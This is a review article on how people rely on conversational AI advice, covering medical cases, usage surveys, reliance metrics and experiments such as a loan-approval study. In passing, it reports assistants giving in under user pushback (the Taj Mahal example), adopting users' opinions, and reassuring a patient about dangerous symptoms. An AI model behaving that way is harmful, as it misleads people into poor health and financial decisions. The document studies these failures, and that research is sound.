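# Conversational AI Assistance in Decision Making and Its Effect on Human Reliance

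## What conversational advice is and what it means to rely on it

Conversational AI assistance in decision making means getting advice by exchanging messages with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that replies in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known assistants of this kind. People ask them about symptoms, jobs, savings and partners, and then decide what to do. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction study whether people follow the advice, and whether they do so when it is right and not when it is wrong. Psychologists asked the same questions about human advisers and cockpit instruments long before chatbots existed, though the instruments could not hold a conversation.

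### A question about double vision

A 63-year-old man in Switzerland had short spells of double vision in the days after a catheter ablation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who had performed it called the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, he was already thinking of a stroke, but he hoped ChatGPT would offer a less serious explanation and save him the trip (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*).

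He asked whether visual disturbance was possible after catheter ablation. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) replied that it was. It listed medication, blood pressure and nerve stimulation as possible causes, told him to inform his doctor, and added that in most cases the problem goes away by itself. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. He recovered fully and went home after two days.

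Saenger and colleagues then described the same condition differently, stating the symptom and asking directly whether it could be a stroke. This time the reply was to seek immediate medical attention. The paper's title attributes the delay to ChatGPT, which is probably too strong, since a doctor had already told the man to seek care and he went to the chatbot hoping for a reason not to. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) rates current systems highly at diagnosis, though still behind doctors at weighing treatments, but even a much better system has to work from what the patient types.

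Older decision aids did not leave that choice to the user. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) point out in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that most research on AI advice concerns a single turn, in which the system shows a prediction, perhaps with an explanation, and the person accepts or overrides it. For example, a risk score on a hospital screen comes from a file or a scan, and a doctor who doubts it cannot ask the system about it. Such static advice, shown once with no chance to reply, is the natural comparison for a chatbot's advice.

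A person using an LLM assistant chooses which facts to mention and can then object, ask for alternatives or start again. The model composes each reply from the conversation so far, so how the person frames the problem affects the answer. The same input can also produce different outputs, as Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu note in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis. They warn that objecting to an answer is a poor way to test it. In their example, a model locates the Taj Mahal correctly but, when asked "Are you sure?", apologises and says it is in Australia.

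Unlike a wrong score, a wrong reply from an LLM usually comes with a fluent argument in its favour. Checking the argument takes effort, and Passi and colleagues describe how people tend instead to treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

### How many people ask, and about what

Asking a chatbot about a symptom is now common. In June 2026, 51% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports from the June survey that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which was the Swiss patient's question. Nearly all of those who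 use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful. A separate KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that a similar share, 32%, had used them for health information in the past year.

People consult conversational AI about more than health. Rahman and colleagues estimate that more than 200 million people a month ask generative AI for financial advice. In a Pew survey from February 2026, one adult in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support.

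Surveys of this sort count looking things up together with asking what to do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to separate the two in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 6% did. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public, and the classifier will have misclassified some conversations. Still, people asked for advice on a wide range of subjects, and in many of them nobody can look up the right answer afterwards.

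Anthropic concedes that transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Counting conversations measures how much people use Claude, but not how much they rely on it.

### Reliance, trust and the difference between them

Reliance is what a person does with advice, and it is observable in their decisions. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A person overrelies by following wrong advice and underrelies by rejecting right advice.

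That last definition requires people to tell good advice from bad, a point Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will make good decisions most of the time, but in their view is merely complying and will comply just as readily when the system fails.

Trust and reliance often move together, which is why researchers long used questionnaires about trust as a substitute for measuring behaviour. In the Swiss case, the two diverged. The man relied on the chatbot's reply by staying at home, even though he suspected a stroke and seriously doubted the reply's conclusion. A day later he stopped relying on it and called the ambulance. Yet he still thought well of the advice when he later talked about the episode, calling it a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment"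 and the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible".

Experiments also find that trust and reliance can change independently. Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a participant's circumstances, people moved further towards its ranking but did not rate it as more trustworthy or more correct. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as AI, but relied on it no less. People also have reasons to rely on AI that have little to do with trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions saving time and reducing workload, and the Swiss patient wanted to avoid a trip to hospital. A designer who reports only that users trust the assistant has therefore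 not shown that they use it well.

The definitions classify advice as either right or wrong, but a chatbot's reply is often partly both. ChatGPT told the man that his symptoms would probably pass, and it also told him to inform his doctor. He acted only on the reassurance, so he overrelied on it and underrelied on the referral, the one sentence that might have helped him.

Fok and Weld, whose argument Passi and colleagues take up, raise a different objection. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the AI is behaving sensibly, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, so it seems harsh to call their reliance inappropriate. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by how well the AI could be expected to do compared with the person. That is fair to the user, but it requires a good estimate of how accurate both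 are on that kind of question, and someone asking about an odd symptom seldom has one. Most experiments judge reliance by the outcome, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Neither standard is much use for questions about whether to leave a job or a partner, where one can only observe how far the person's opinion shifted.

### What earlier research led people to expect

In a standard psychology experiment on advice, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 such datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when they had no particular information about the adviser's quality, 48% when the adviser sounded expert and 32% when the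 adviser sounded poor. The average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one, so people would normally do well to move about halfway. Most move less, which researchers call egocentric discounting. The adviser's apparent quality also mattered strikingly little, as people gave supposedly poor advice two thirds of the weight they gave supposedly expert advice.

People may discount advice because they anchor on their first estimate. Another explanation, set out in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that they know their own reasons but cannot see the adviser's. If the second explanation is correct, people should discount a chatbot's advice less, because chatbots supply reasons on request. This would not necessarily improve decisions, since reasons can also lead people to give bad advice more weight.

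Missing information cannot fully explain why people underweight advice, however. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. Participants gave too much weight to their own judgement even when the experimenters told them how good they and the adviser were, and this hurt their results most when the adviser was best. The advisers gave a judgement and a level of confidence but no argument, so the experiment does not show what effect an argument would have had.

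Research on automated aids found nearly the reverse, a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, known as automation bias. *Chatbots as decision aids* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023) recounts work on cockpit aids in which people acted on the aid's false alarms and missed the events that it missed. It also describes a study of legal decisions in which people agreed with an expert system's wrong advice 79% of the time, although they had a lawyer's correct analysis in front of them. Based on this research, one would expect people to accept a chatbot's advice without checking it.

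Two further findings are algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. In algorithm aversion, people avoid accurate algorithms. Ibrahim and colleagues list past errors among its causes, which suggests that people will stop using a chatbot once they catch it in a mistake. In algorithm appreciation, people move further towards a recommendation when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than from other people, even on a question such as who will be attracted to whom. This suggests that a chatbot starts with an advantage. Both findings can hold, because a person may favour an algorithm until it visibly fails. With LLMs, people may never notice the failure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, LLMs present invented content in the same confident language as fact.

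Amiot and colleagues tested whether people follow advice in a chat more when they think it comes from a chatbot or from a person. They put 20 questions about wilderness survival to 48 people over a messaging platform. Half believed they were talking to a chatbot and half to a researcher called Hugo, but in both groups a human sent the messages from the same script. When the assistant contradicted them, people changed their answer 64% of the time for the supposed chatbot and 31% of the time for Hugo. When the contradiction came without any hint, the figures were 50% and 13%. Participants justified their answers 75 times to Hugo and 4 times to the supposed chatbot. The study is small, and the supposed chatbot also replied faster than Hugo, so the label was not the only difference between the groups. No language model took part, so the result concerns people's expectations of a chatbot rather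 than the effect of a chatbot's arguments.

### Two rival expectations

This background suggests two views of what conversation does to advice. The hopeful view is that dialogue makes people think harder, because they have to put the problem into words and can ask why or raise facts that do not fit. Passi and colleagues cite early evidence that conversations of several turns reduce overreliance by helping people judge whether an answer is correct. If this is right, people who talk with an assistant should follow good advice more often and bad advice less often than people who only read the same advice.

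The other view is that dialogue makes advice more convincing whether it is right or wrong, because the assistant answers every doubt fluently, responds to the person's circumstances, and often adopts their opinion. A possible example is the July 2026 lawsuit described in *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026). The suit alleges that Scott Winters consulted ChatGPT about dizzy spells and that, over time, the chatbot stopped recommending a doctor and told him his symptoms were "not something dangerous". He was later hospitalized with a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. These are one party's claims, and a single case could not show whether dialogue generally has this effect.

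Rahman and colleagues cite experiments on both sides. The hopeful view also depends on people using the conversation, but in a survey they quote, one in five Americans who followed financial advice from generative AI acted immediately without asking a follow-up question.

Both views predict that conversation will lead more people to the right answer when the assistant is right. So if the assistant is nearly always right in a trial, conversation will look beneficial whichever view is correct. The two views make different predictions only when the advice is wrong. A test to decide between them therefore has to include wrong advice, along with a comparison group that reads the same advice but cannot reply.

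## Measuring reliance on a chatbot's advice

To know whether someone relied on a chatbot, a researcher has to know what that person would have decided without it. Most experimenters ask people for their decision before showing them the chatbot's advice, as psychologists do in experiments on human advice. Researchers call this design a two-stage decision, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use it.

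### Scoring a two-stage decision

With a chatbot and a yes/no question, the procedure has four steps:

1. The participant reads a case, such as a description of a symptom, and answers alone. Does this person need a doctor today? Many experimenters also ask how confident the participant is.
2. The participant discusses the case with the assistant, which recommends an answer.
3. The participant answers again and is free to keep or change the first answer.
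4. The experimenter marks the first answer, the advice and the final answer as right or wrong.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed the scoring method that nearly half of the reviewed experiments use. The method counts only decisions in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. If both gave the same answer and the person kept it, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If the person dropped that shared answer, Schemmer and colleagues regard the outcome as collaboration, not reliance.

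That is sensible for a system that only outputs a label. In a conversation, though, a person and a chatbot might both start with wrong answers and reach the right one together. The hopeful view of dialogue predicts this, so a study of chatbots should count such cases and report them separately.

Four outcomes remain. If the person was wrong and the AI was right, switching to the AI's answer is good and keeping the original answer is underreliance. If the person was right and the AI was wrong, keeping the original answer is good and switching is overreliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas for measuring reliance when people choose between options, and weight of advice is the equivalent measure when they estimate numbers.

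| Measure | Formula | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | any choice between options |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ decisions with initial disagreement | any choice between options |
| RAIR (relative positive AI reliance) | switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | choices with a right answer |
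| RSR (relative positive self-reliance) | right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | choices with a right answer |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | numerical estimates |

Appropriate reliance requires both a high RAIR and a high RSR. A high RAIR means that people accept correction when they need it, and a high RSR means that they keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it.

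For questions that have better and worse answers but no single right one, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measures reliance by whether following the LLM's advice would have improved the person's result. Keeping one's own answer counts as good if the advice was no better.

When a question has no right answer, the agreement and switch fractions can still measure influence, but not whether the influence was good. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, recorded whether participants approved of an expert before and after they talked with an AI. With every version of the AI, between 38% and 44% of participants went from approval to rejection. To attribute such a change to the advice, a researcher also needs a group that answers twice without advice, because some people change their minds on a second look.

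### One hundred decisions

Suppose people make 100 yes/no decisions with an assistant's help. Their RAIR is 0.6 and their RSR is 0.2, and they keep their answer whenever the assistant agrees with it.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 45 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 0.6 × 25 = 15 |
| Only the person | 15 | 0.2 × 15 = 3 |
| Neither | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 63 |

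Alone, the people would have scored 60 (45 + 15) and the AI 70 (45 + 25). With perfect reliance, the people would have scored 85, because they would have ended on the right answer whenever they or the AI had it.

A developer could truthfully report that the assistant raised accuracy from 60% to 63%, even though these people gave up 12 of the 15 right answers that it disputed. The agreement fraction is no more informative, because the 87 final answers that match the AI's combine the 60 where both agreed from the start, the 15 good switches and the 12 bad ones. The switch fraction, 27 out of 40 or 68%, also mixes good switches with bad ones.

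A second group, with a RAIR of 0.24 and an RSR of 0.8, makes 6 good switches and keeps 12 right answers, so it also scores 63. The two groups need opposite remedies, because the first follows the assistant's wrong advice and the second ignores most of its corrections. Similar accuracy can mask different reliance in real data too. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a loan-approval experiment in which accuracy was 62% without an explanatory interface and 63% with an LLM to discuss the advice, but RSR was 0.57 without the interface and 0.11 with the LLM.

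*To Rely or Not to Rely?* combines the two measures by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, or RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR). For the first group this ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. A ratio below 1 means that people followed the assistant more readily when it was wrong. Switching at random in 68% of disagreements would have given the first group about 67 right answers instead of 63.

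They would have done even better by always accepting the advice, which scores 70. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person improves on the AI's score only if RSR times the number of cases where only the person was right exceeds (1 − RAIR) times the number where only the AI was right. Here the two products are 3 and 10, and the difference of 7 is why they scored 63 instead of 70.

Fok and Weld's objection in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) applies here. People who cannot tell this assistant's good answers from its bad ones do best to accept them all, even though their RSR is then zero. Schemmer and colleagues concede this for errors with no recognisable pattern. A low RSR is therefore a clear failure only if people had some way to spot the error, and an experimenter should check that they did.

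The ratio also helps in reinterpreting published results. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. Without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%, so participants followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, a ratio of 1.05. The paper takes the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but with a ratio so close to 1, it looks more like a general reluctance to follow advice. When the classifier highlighted the words behind its prediction, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR barely changed, which raised the ratio to about 1.27.

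Definitions of overreliance also differ between papers. About half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review count every acceptance of wrong advice, including cases where the person was already wrong. Counting this way raises overreliance in the worked example from 12 out of 15 (80%) to 27 out of 30 (90%). The same approach changes underreliance far more, from 10 out of 25 (40%) to 10 out of 70 (14%), because the denominator then includes all the cases where the AI confirmed a right answer. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking their denominators first.

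Studies should report results for right and wrong advice separately, whichever definition they use. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a detectable difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

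### Numerical estimates and the choice of measure

If a person first guesses 200, the chatbot says 300 and the person settles on 240, the weight of advice is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4. Zero means that the person ignored the advice and one means that they adopted it. When the advice is close to the first guess, a small change can produce an extreme weight. Someone who guesses 298, hears 300 and settles on 304 gets a weight of 3, although their estimate changed by only 6. Researchers therefore often exclude cases where the advice is close to the first guess and limit the weights to between zero and one.

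Even after such repairs, the result depends on the averaging method. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a city manager for a university course assignment. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw a recommendation and forecast again. The recommendation was labelled as coming from a company AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The experimenters had set all the numbers in advance, so no live AI took part.

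Liu and Sinchaisri summarised the same forecasts using both the average weight of advice and a fitted weight. The fitted weight is the single number *w* that best predicts everyone's revisions, assuming each person moves a fraction *w* of the way to the advice.

| Source of advice | Average weight of advice | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
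| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The company AI ranks last by one measure and first by the other. The overall level of reliance also depends on the measure. Participants stayed closer to their own view than to the advice when judged by the average weight of advice, much like typical advice-takers in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, but they moved more than halfway toward the advice when judged by the fitted weight.

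The average and the fitted weight differ because the average counts every participant equally, while the fitted weight counts each forecast in proportion to the square of the gap between the first estimate and the advice. For example, if the gap is 10 in one forecast and the person moves 2, the weight is 0.2. If the gap is 100 in another and the person moves 70, the weight is 0.7. The average is 0.45, but the fitted weight is (10 × 2 + 100 × 70) ÷ (10² + 100²), or about 0.70, because the forecast with the larger gap counts 100 times as much. So the participants probably moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their own forecast. Liu and Sinchaisri also varied the rules for small gaps and extreme values, and the averages hardly changed, so those rules do not explain the difference.

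Neither ranking of the three advisers is reliable. The uncertainty intervals for the fitted weights overlap widely, and none of the differences in average weight of advice is statistically significant. Each adviser also appeared on different tasks in a fixed order. The average is the better measure for a designer who wants to know how much a typical user defers, while the fitted weight is more informative for one who worries about large disagreements. It is best to choose between the measures before seeing the data and to publish both.

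Both measures start from advice already on the screen. In another part of the experiment, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Some had tried and run out of time, but 20 of the 69 never obtained the advice in any of the ten rounds that required a code. An experiment that gives every participant a chatbot measures what people do with advice once they have it, but provides little evidence of how many would have asked for it.

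### What conversation complicates

These measures assume that the AI gives one recommendation and doesn't change it, but a chatbot may change its recommendation during the conversation. Suppose a participant first decides that a symptom can wait. The assistant recommends seeing a doctor, the participant objects, the assistant backs down, and the participant's final answer is still to wait. An experimenter who compares that answer with the assistant's first recommendation would record underreliance, because the participant rejected good advice, while one who compares it with the last recommendation would record overreliance, because the participant agreed with bad advice.

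One remedy is for the experimenter to decide in advance what the assistant will recommend for each question, and let the LLM explain and defend it in its own words. In a study by He and colleagues, a separate model made the prediction and GPT-4 only discussed it. This design keeps the formulas valid and lets the experimenter control how often the advice is wrong, but it is less realistic because an ordinary chatbot might give in when the user disagrees.

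If a study must let the assistant change its recommendation, coders can read the transcripts and record what the assistant recommends after each turn. The coders should not know the participant's final decision, and the researchers should decide beforehand which recommendation will count as the assistant's advice.

Coding the transcripts also helps researchers account for differences in the text each participant reads. One participant may get a clear argument, another a rambling one, and a third a correct recommendation with a false reason. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that scores the advice and its explanation separately, because either can be wrong on its own. Coders of chatbot transcripts can do the same. Researchers also need many conversations per question, so that one unusually persuasive reply does not skew the result.

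*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that outcomes alone do not distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance. Every formula above gives the same result for two people who accept the same advice, even if only one of them checked it. Transcripts and logs are more useful for showing how people reached a decision. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), for instance, people could open the evidence behind an AI's fact-checks. They opened it less often when the AI gave an explanation in ordinary language, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Transcripts cannot replace the final answer, however, because they leave users' later decisions largely unobserved, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

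A weakness of the two-stage design is that asking for a first answer may change how people respond to the advice. Schemmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that working through a problem first reduces overreliance. People may also become attached to their first answer, which Schemmer and colleagues suspect contributed to the low RAIR in their own experiment. Outside the laboratory, many people ask a chatbot before forming an opinion, so two-stage tests may well underestimate how far they will follow its advice.

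To check whether giving a first answer changes how people rely on advice, researchers can add a group that skips this step but gets the same questions and the same mix of right and wrong advice. They cannot calculate RAIR or RSR for this group, but they can compare its final accuracy with that of the two-stage group, separately for right and wrong advice. If people who skipped the first answer do worse when the advice is wrong, giving one protected the others from bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest another method, predicting each first answer with a model built from people who solved the same tasks without AI. They regard both methods as approximations.

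If participants type their first answer into the chat, the chatbot may simply agree with it. The experimenter should therefore collect first answers on a separate page and note in the transcript whether participants revealed them to the chatbot.

### Why ratings of trust are not enough

Asking people how much they trust an assistant is much easier than observing whether they follow its advice, but their answers can misrepresent how much they rely on it. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned from feedback how an unhelpful assistant performed. They rated its reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

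Even when participants received no feedback and followed good and bad advisers alike, their ratings tracked the advisers' quality to some extent, so they had noticed differences that they did not act on. A questionnaire can therefore help to explain a failure of reliance, for instance by showing whether people missed the errors or saw them and deferred anyway.

A rise in trust also doesn't show whether people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues found that people who trusted the classifier more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they followed more right advice and more wrong advice. Highlighting words raised RAIR without raising trust, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the only improvement in the experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade*, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only modestly, once the analysis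 controlled for people's initial position.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose a designer hopes that a warning will raise the share of wrong advice that people reject from 20% to 30%. The number of decisions needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the required sample size.

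The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions made by the same person are not. Some people defer every time and others hardly ever, so a fifth answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from somebody new. With *m* decisions per person and a within-person correlation of *ρ*, the required number of decisions must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For five decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, which raises the requirement to 522 decisions, or about 105 people, per group. If the sample size were calculated as though the answers were independent, the study would have only 58 people per group and far less power than intended.

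RSR is calculated only from decisions in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. These made up 15 of the 100 decisions in the worked example, so each participant would have to answer about 33 questions to supply five. Experimenters can ask fewer questions if they make the AI wrong more often. Schemmer and colleagues had a classifier that was right 86% of the time, but they chose 16 reviews per person so that it was right on only half of them. Participants then see a much less accurate adviser than the real one, and may become more suspicious of it.

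The alternative is a long series of tasks, which may itself produce overreliance. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, list experiments with 20 to 50 tasks per person and ask whether participants get tired and stop checking. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation, with predictions from a simple statistical model that was wrong once in every five tasks. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others did five at a time with at least an hour between sessions.

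In the single sitting, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five tasks, from roughly 47% to 60%, while the time per task fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Participants may have grown careless, or they may have come to trust the model, in which case the same would happen with a real product. The short sessions should have separated the two explanations, but they did not clearly reduce overreliance, and in one analysis it was higher. Participants found the repeated sessions annoying, so the sessions may not have given them the rest that the researchers intended. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cause remains unclear.

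A cautious designer can still act on the result by randomising the order of the questions and reporting overreliance by position, which will show whether overreliance rises during the session. The designer can also recruit more people and ask each of them fewer questions. In the sample-size example, going from ten relevant decisions per person to five increases each group only from 82 people to 105 and halves the length of the session.

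Even in shorter sessions, participants may have little reason to care about the task. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The review also cites evidence that people overrely less when a right answer is worth more to them. Artificial tasks may therefore exaggerate overreliance, while asking participants for an initial answer probably reduces it. Researchers cannot assume that these two errors cancel out.

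## Comparing conversation with other ways of giving the same advice

A comparison group that gets the same advice but cannot reply is difficult to arrange. People who chat with an assistant usually read more, spend longer and see different reasons for the advice than people who look at a chart, and any of these differences could affect their decisions.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 420 students answered reasoning questions alone, and an AI assistant then challenged each student on the correct answer they were most confident in. Students who could discuss the question with an LLM for up to five minutes switched to the wrong answer 42% of the time. Students who saw only a line naming the wrong answer as correct switched 17% of the time. The line gave no reasons, so the 25-point gap may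 come from the arguments, the chance to reply, or both. A fairer comparison would have given the second group the same arguments in writing.

Written arguments change reliance even when people cannot reply to them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they also read a neutral explanation by an LLM, but the most forceful explanations did not increase reliance further. In a puzzle task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read LLM explanations recovered from the AI's wrong predictions 16% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw the AI's estimated probabilities instead. The differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). If a chatbot persuades people more than a bare prediction does, its text alone may therefore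 explain the difference.

Time is another possible explanation, and it could work in either direction, since a longer session gives people more chance to think but also tires them. In another of the student experiments, conversations with more messages were slightly less persuasive, but this doesn't show that length reduced persuasion, because students who were hard to convince probably argued for longer.

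The quality of the answers is even harder to control, because an LLM may garble a figure that a chart shows correctly, or add a reason that the chart does not contain. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) avoided this problem when comparing a chat with a dashboard, a screen of charts and controls, for explaining a heart-disease prediction. In the chat, the LLM only identified which analysis the user wanted. A separate program ran the analysis and displayed the result in a fixed template. The LLM never received the result, so it could not garble or add to it. The dashboard offered the same analyses of the same predictions.

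The five participants found the chat easier to start with and the dashboard better for seeing everything at once, and the three whom the researchers interviewed all wanted a tool that combined the two. Five people are far too few to show whether either interface made anyone follow wrong predictions.

To test a free-flowing chatbot, an experimenter could instead pair participants who gave the same first answer. One talks with the assistant, and the other reads the transcript. Both see the same words, but only the person talking with the assistant can influence them. The transcript may address doubts the reader doesn't have, but this doesn't make the comparison unfair, because answering a person's own doubts is part of what conversation is supposed to do. Adding a group that sees only the recommendation would show how much the text contributes.

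### The loan-approval experiment

He and colleagues gave everyone the same predictions but did not pair participants in this way. They recruited 306 people online to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants saw eleven facts about each applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and made a two-stage decision with a statistical model's prediction as the advice. The researchers picked the cases so that the model was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot, people working without AI had been right about 60% of the time.

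The five groups differed only in how they could explore the reasons for the prediction:

- The control group saw the prediction without any explanation.
- The dashboard group could switch between five kinds of explanation. One showed which facts had counted most, for example, and another the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction.
- A scripted chat offered the same explanations through buttons and menus.
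- A second scripted chat also prompted participants to compare the explanations with the facts that they themselves had named as most important.
- In the LLM chat, participants could type any question. GPT-4 chose a suitable explanation and elaborated on it in its own words.

| Group | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 |
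| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chat with prompts | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 |
| LLM chat | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and all of them would have done better by accepting every prediction. RSR, the share of correct initial answers that people kept when the AI disagreed, roughly halved with the dashboard and was lowest with the LLM.

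Together, the agreement fraction and accuracy show how often each group followed right and wrong predictions. Seven of the model's ten predictions were right and three were wrong. In the LLM group, an average of 8.9 of the ten final answers matched the model's and 6.3 were right. If *a* is the number of right predictions followed and *b* the number of wrong ones, then *a* + *b* = 8.9 and *a* + (3 − *b*) = 6.3, which gives *a* = 6.1 and *b* = 2.8. These participants therefore followed 87% of the right predictions and 93% of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives 86% and 85% for the dashboard, 90% and 87% for the simpler scripted chat, and 76% and 70% for the control group.

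Every kind of explanation made people more likely to accept the predictions. Replacing the dashboard with GPT-4 barely changed how much they relied on correct predictions but made them accept more incorrect ones.

### How far the loan results can be trusted

The paper's abstract states that LLM-powered conversation amplified overreliance. This holds in comparison with the dashboard, where the difference in RSR is statistically significant. But the paper reports no significant difference between the LLM chat and either scripted chat (RSRs of 0.23 and 0.26), or between the scripted chats and the dashboard. The scripted chats come closest to testing conversation alone, because they changed the form of delivery but kept the wording of the explanations fixed, and their effect was too small to detect. However, users of the scripted chats chose their questions from a menu, which is a very limited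 form of conversation.

The evidence from the LLM group is also weaker than that from the other groups. He and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses for the first four groups before collecting data. They added the LLM group as a follow-up, apparently outside the original random assignment, so its 61 members may have differed from the other participants in ways that random assignment would normally even out.

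The length of the task is another serious possible explanation. All participants received £4, plus 5p for each right decision, for a task that the researchers expected to take half an hour. The LLM group took 62 minutes on average, nearly twice as long as the dashboard group. People earning about half the expected hourly rate may well start accepting whatever the model predicts. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of GPT-4's replies.

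The groups also chose different explanations. Participants in the scripted chats asked more often how a given fact generally affects creditworthiness, about 14 times each on average, compared with 4 in the LLM group. The LLM group asked more often about the specific prediction they were shown. Explanations of a specific prediction give people reasons to believe it, even when it is wrong, whereas general information about the model could help them notice a mistake. Some participants also asked GPT-4 for its own opinion of the applicant, which neither the dashboard nor the scripted chats could give.

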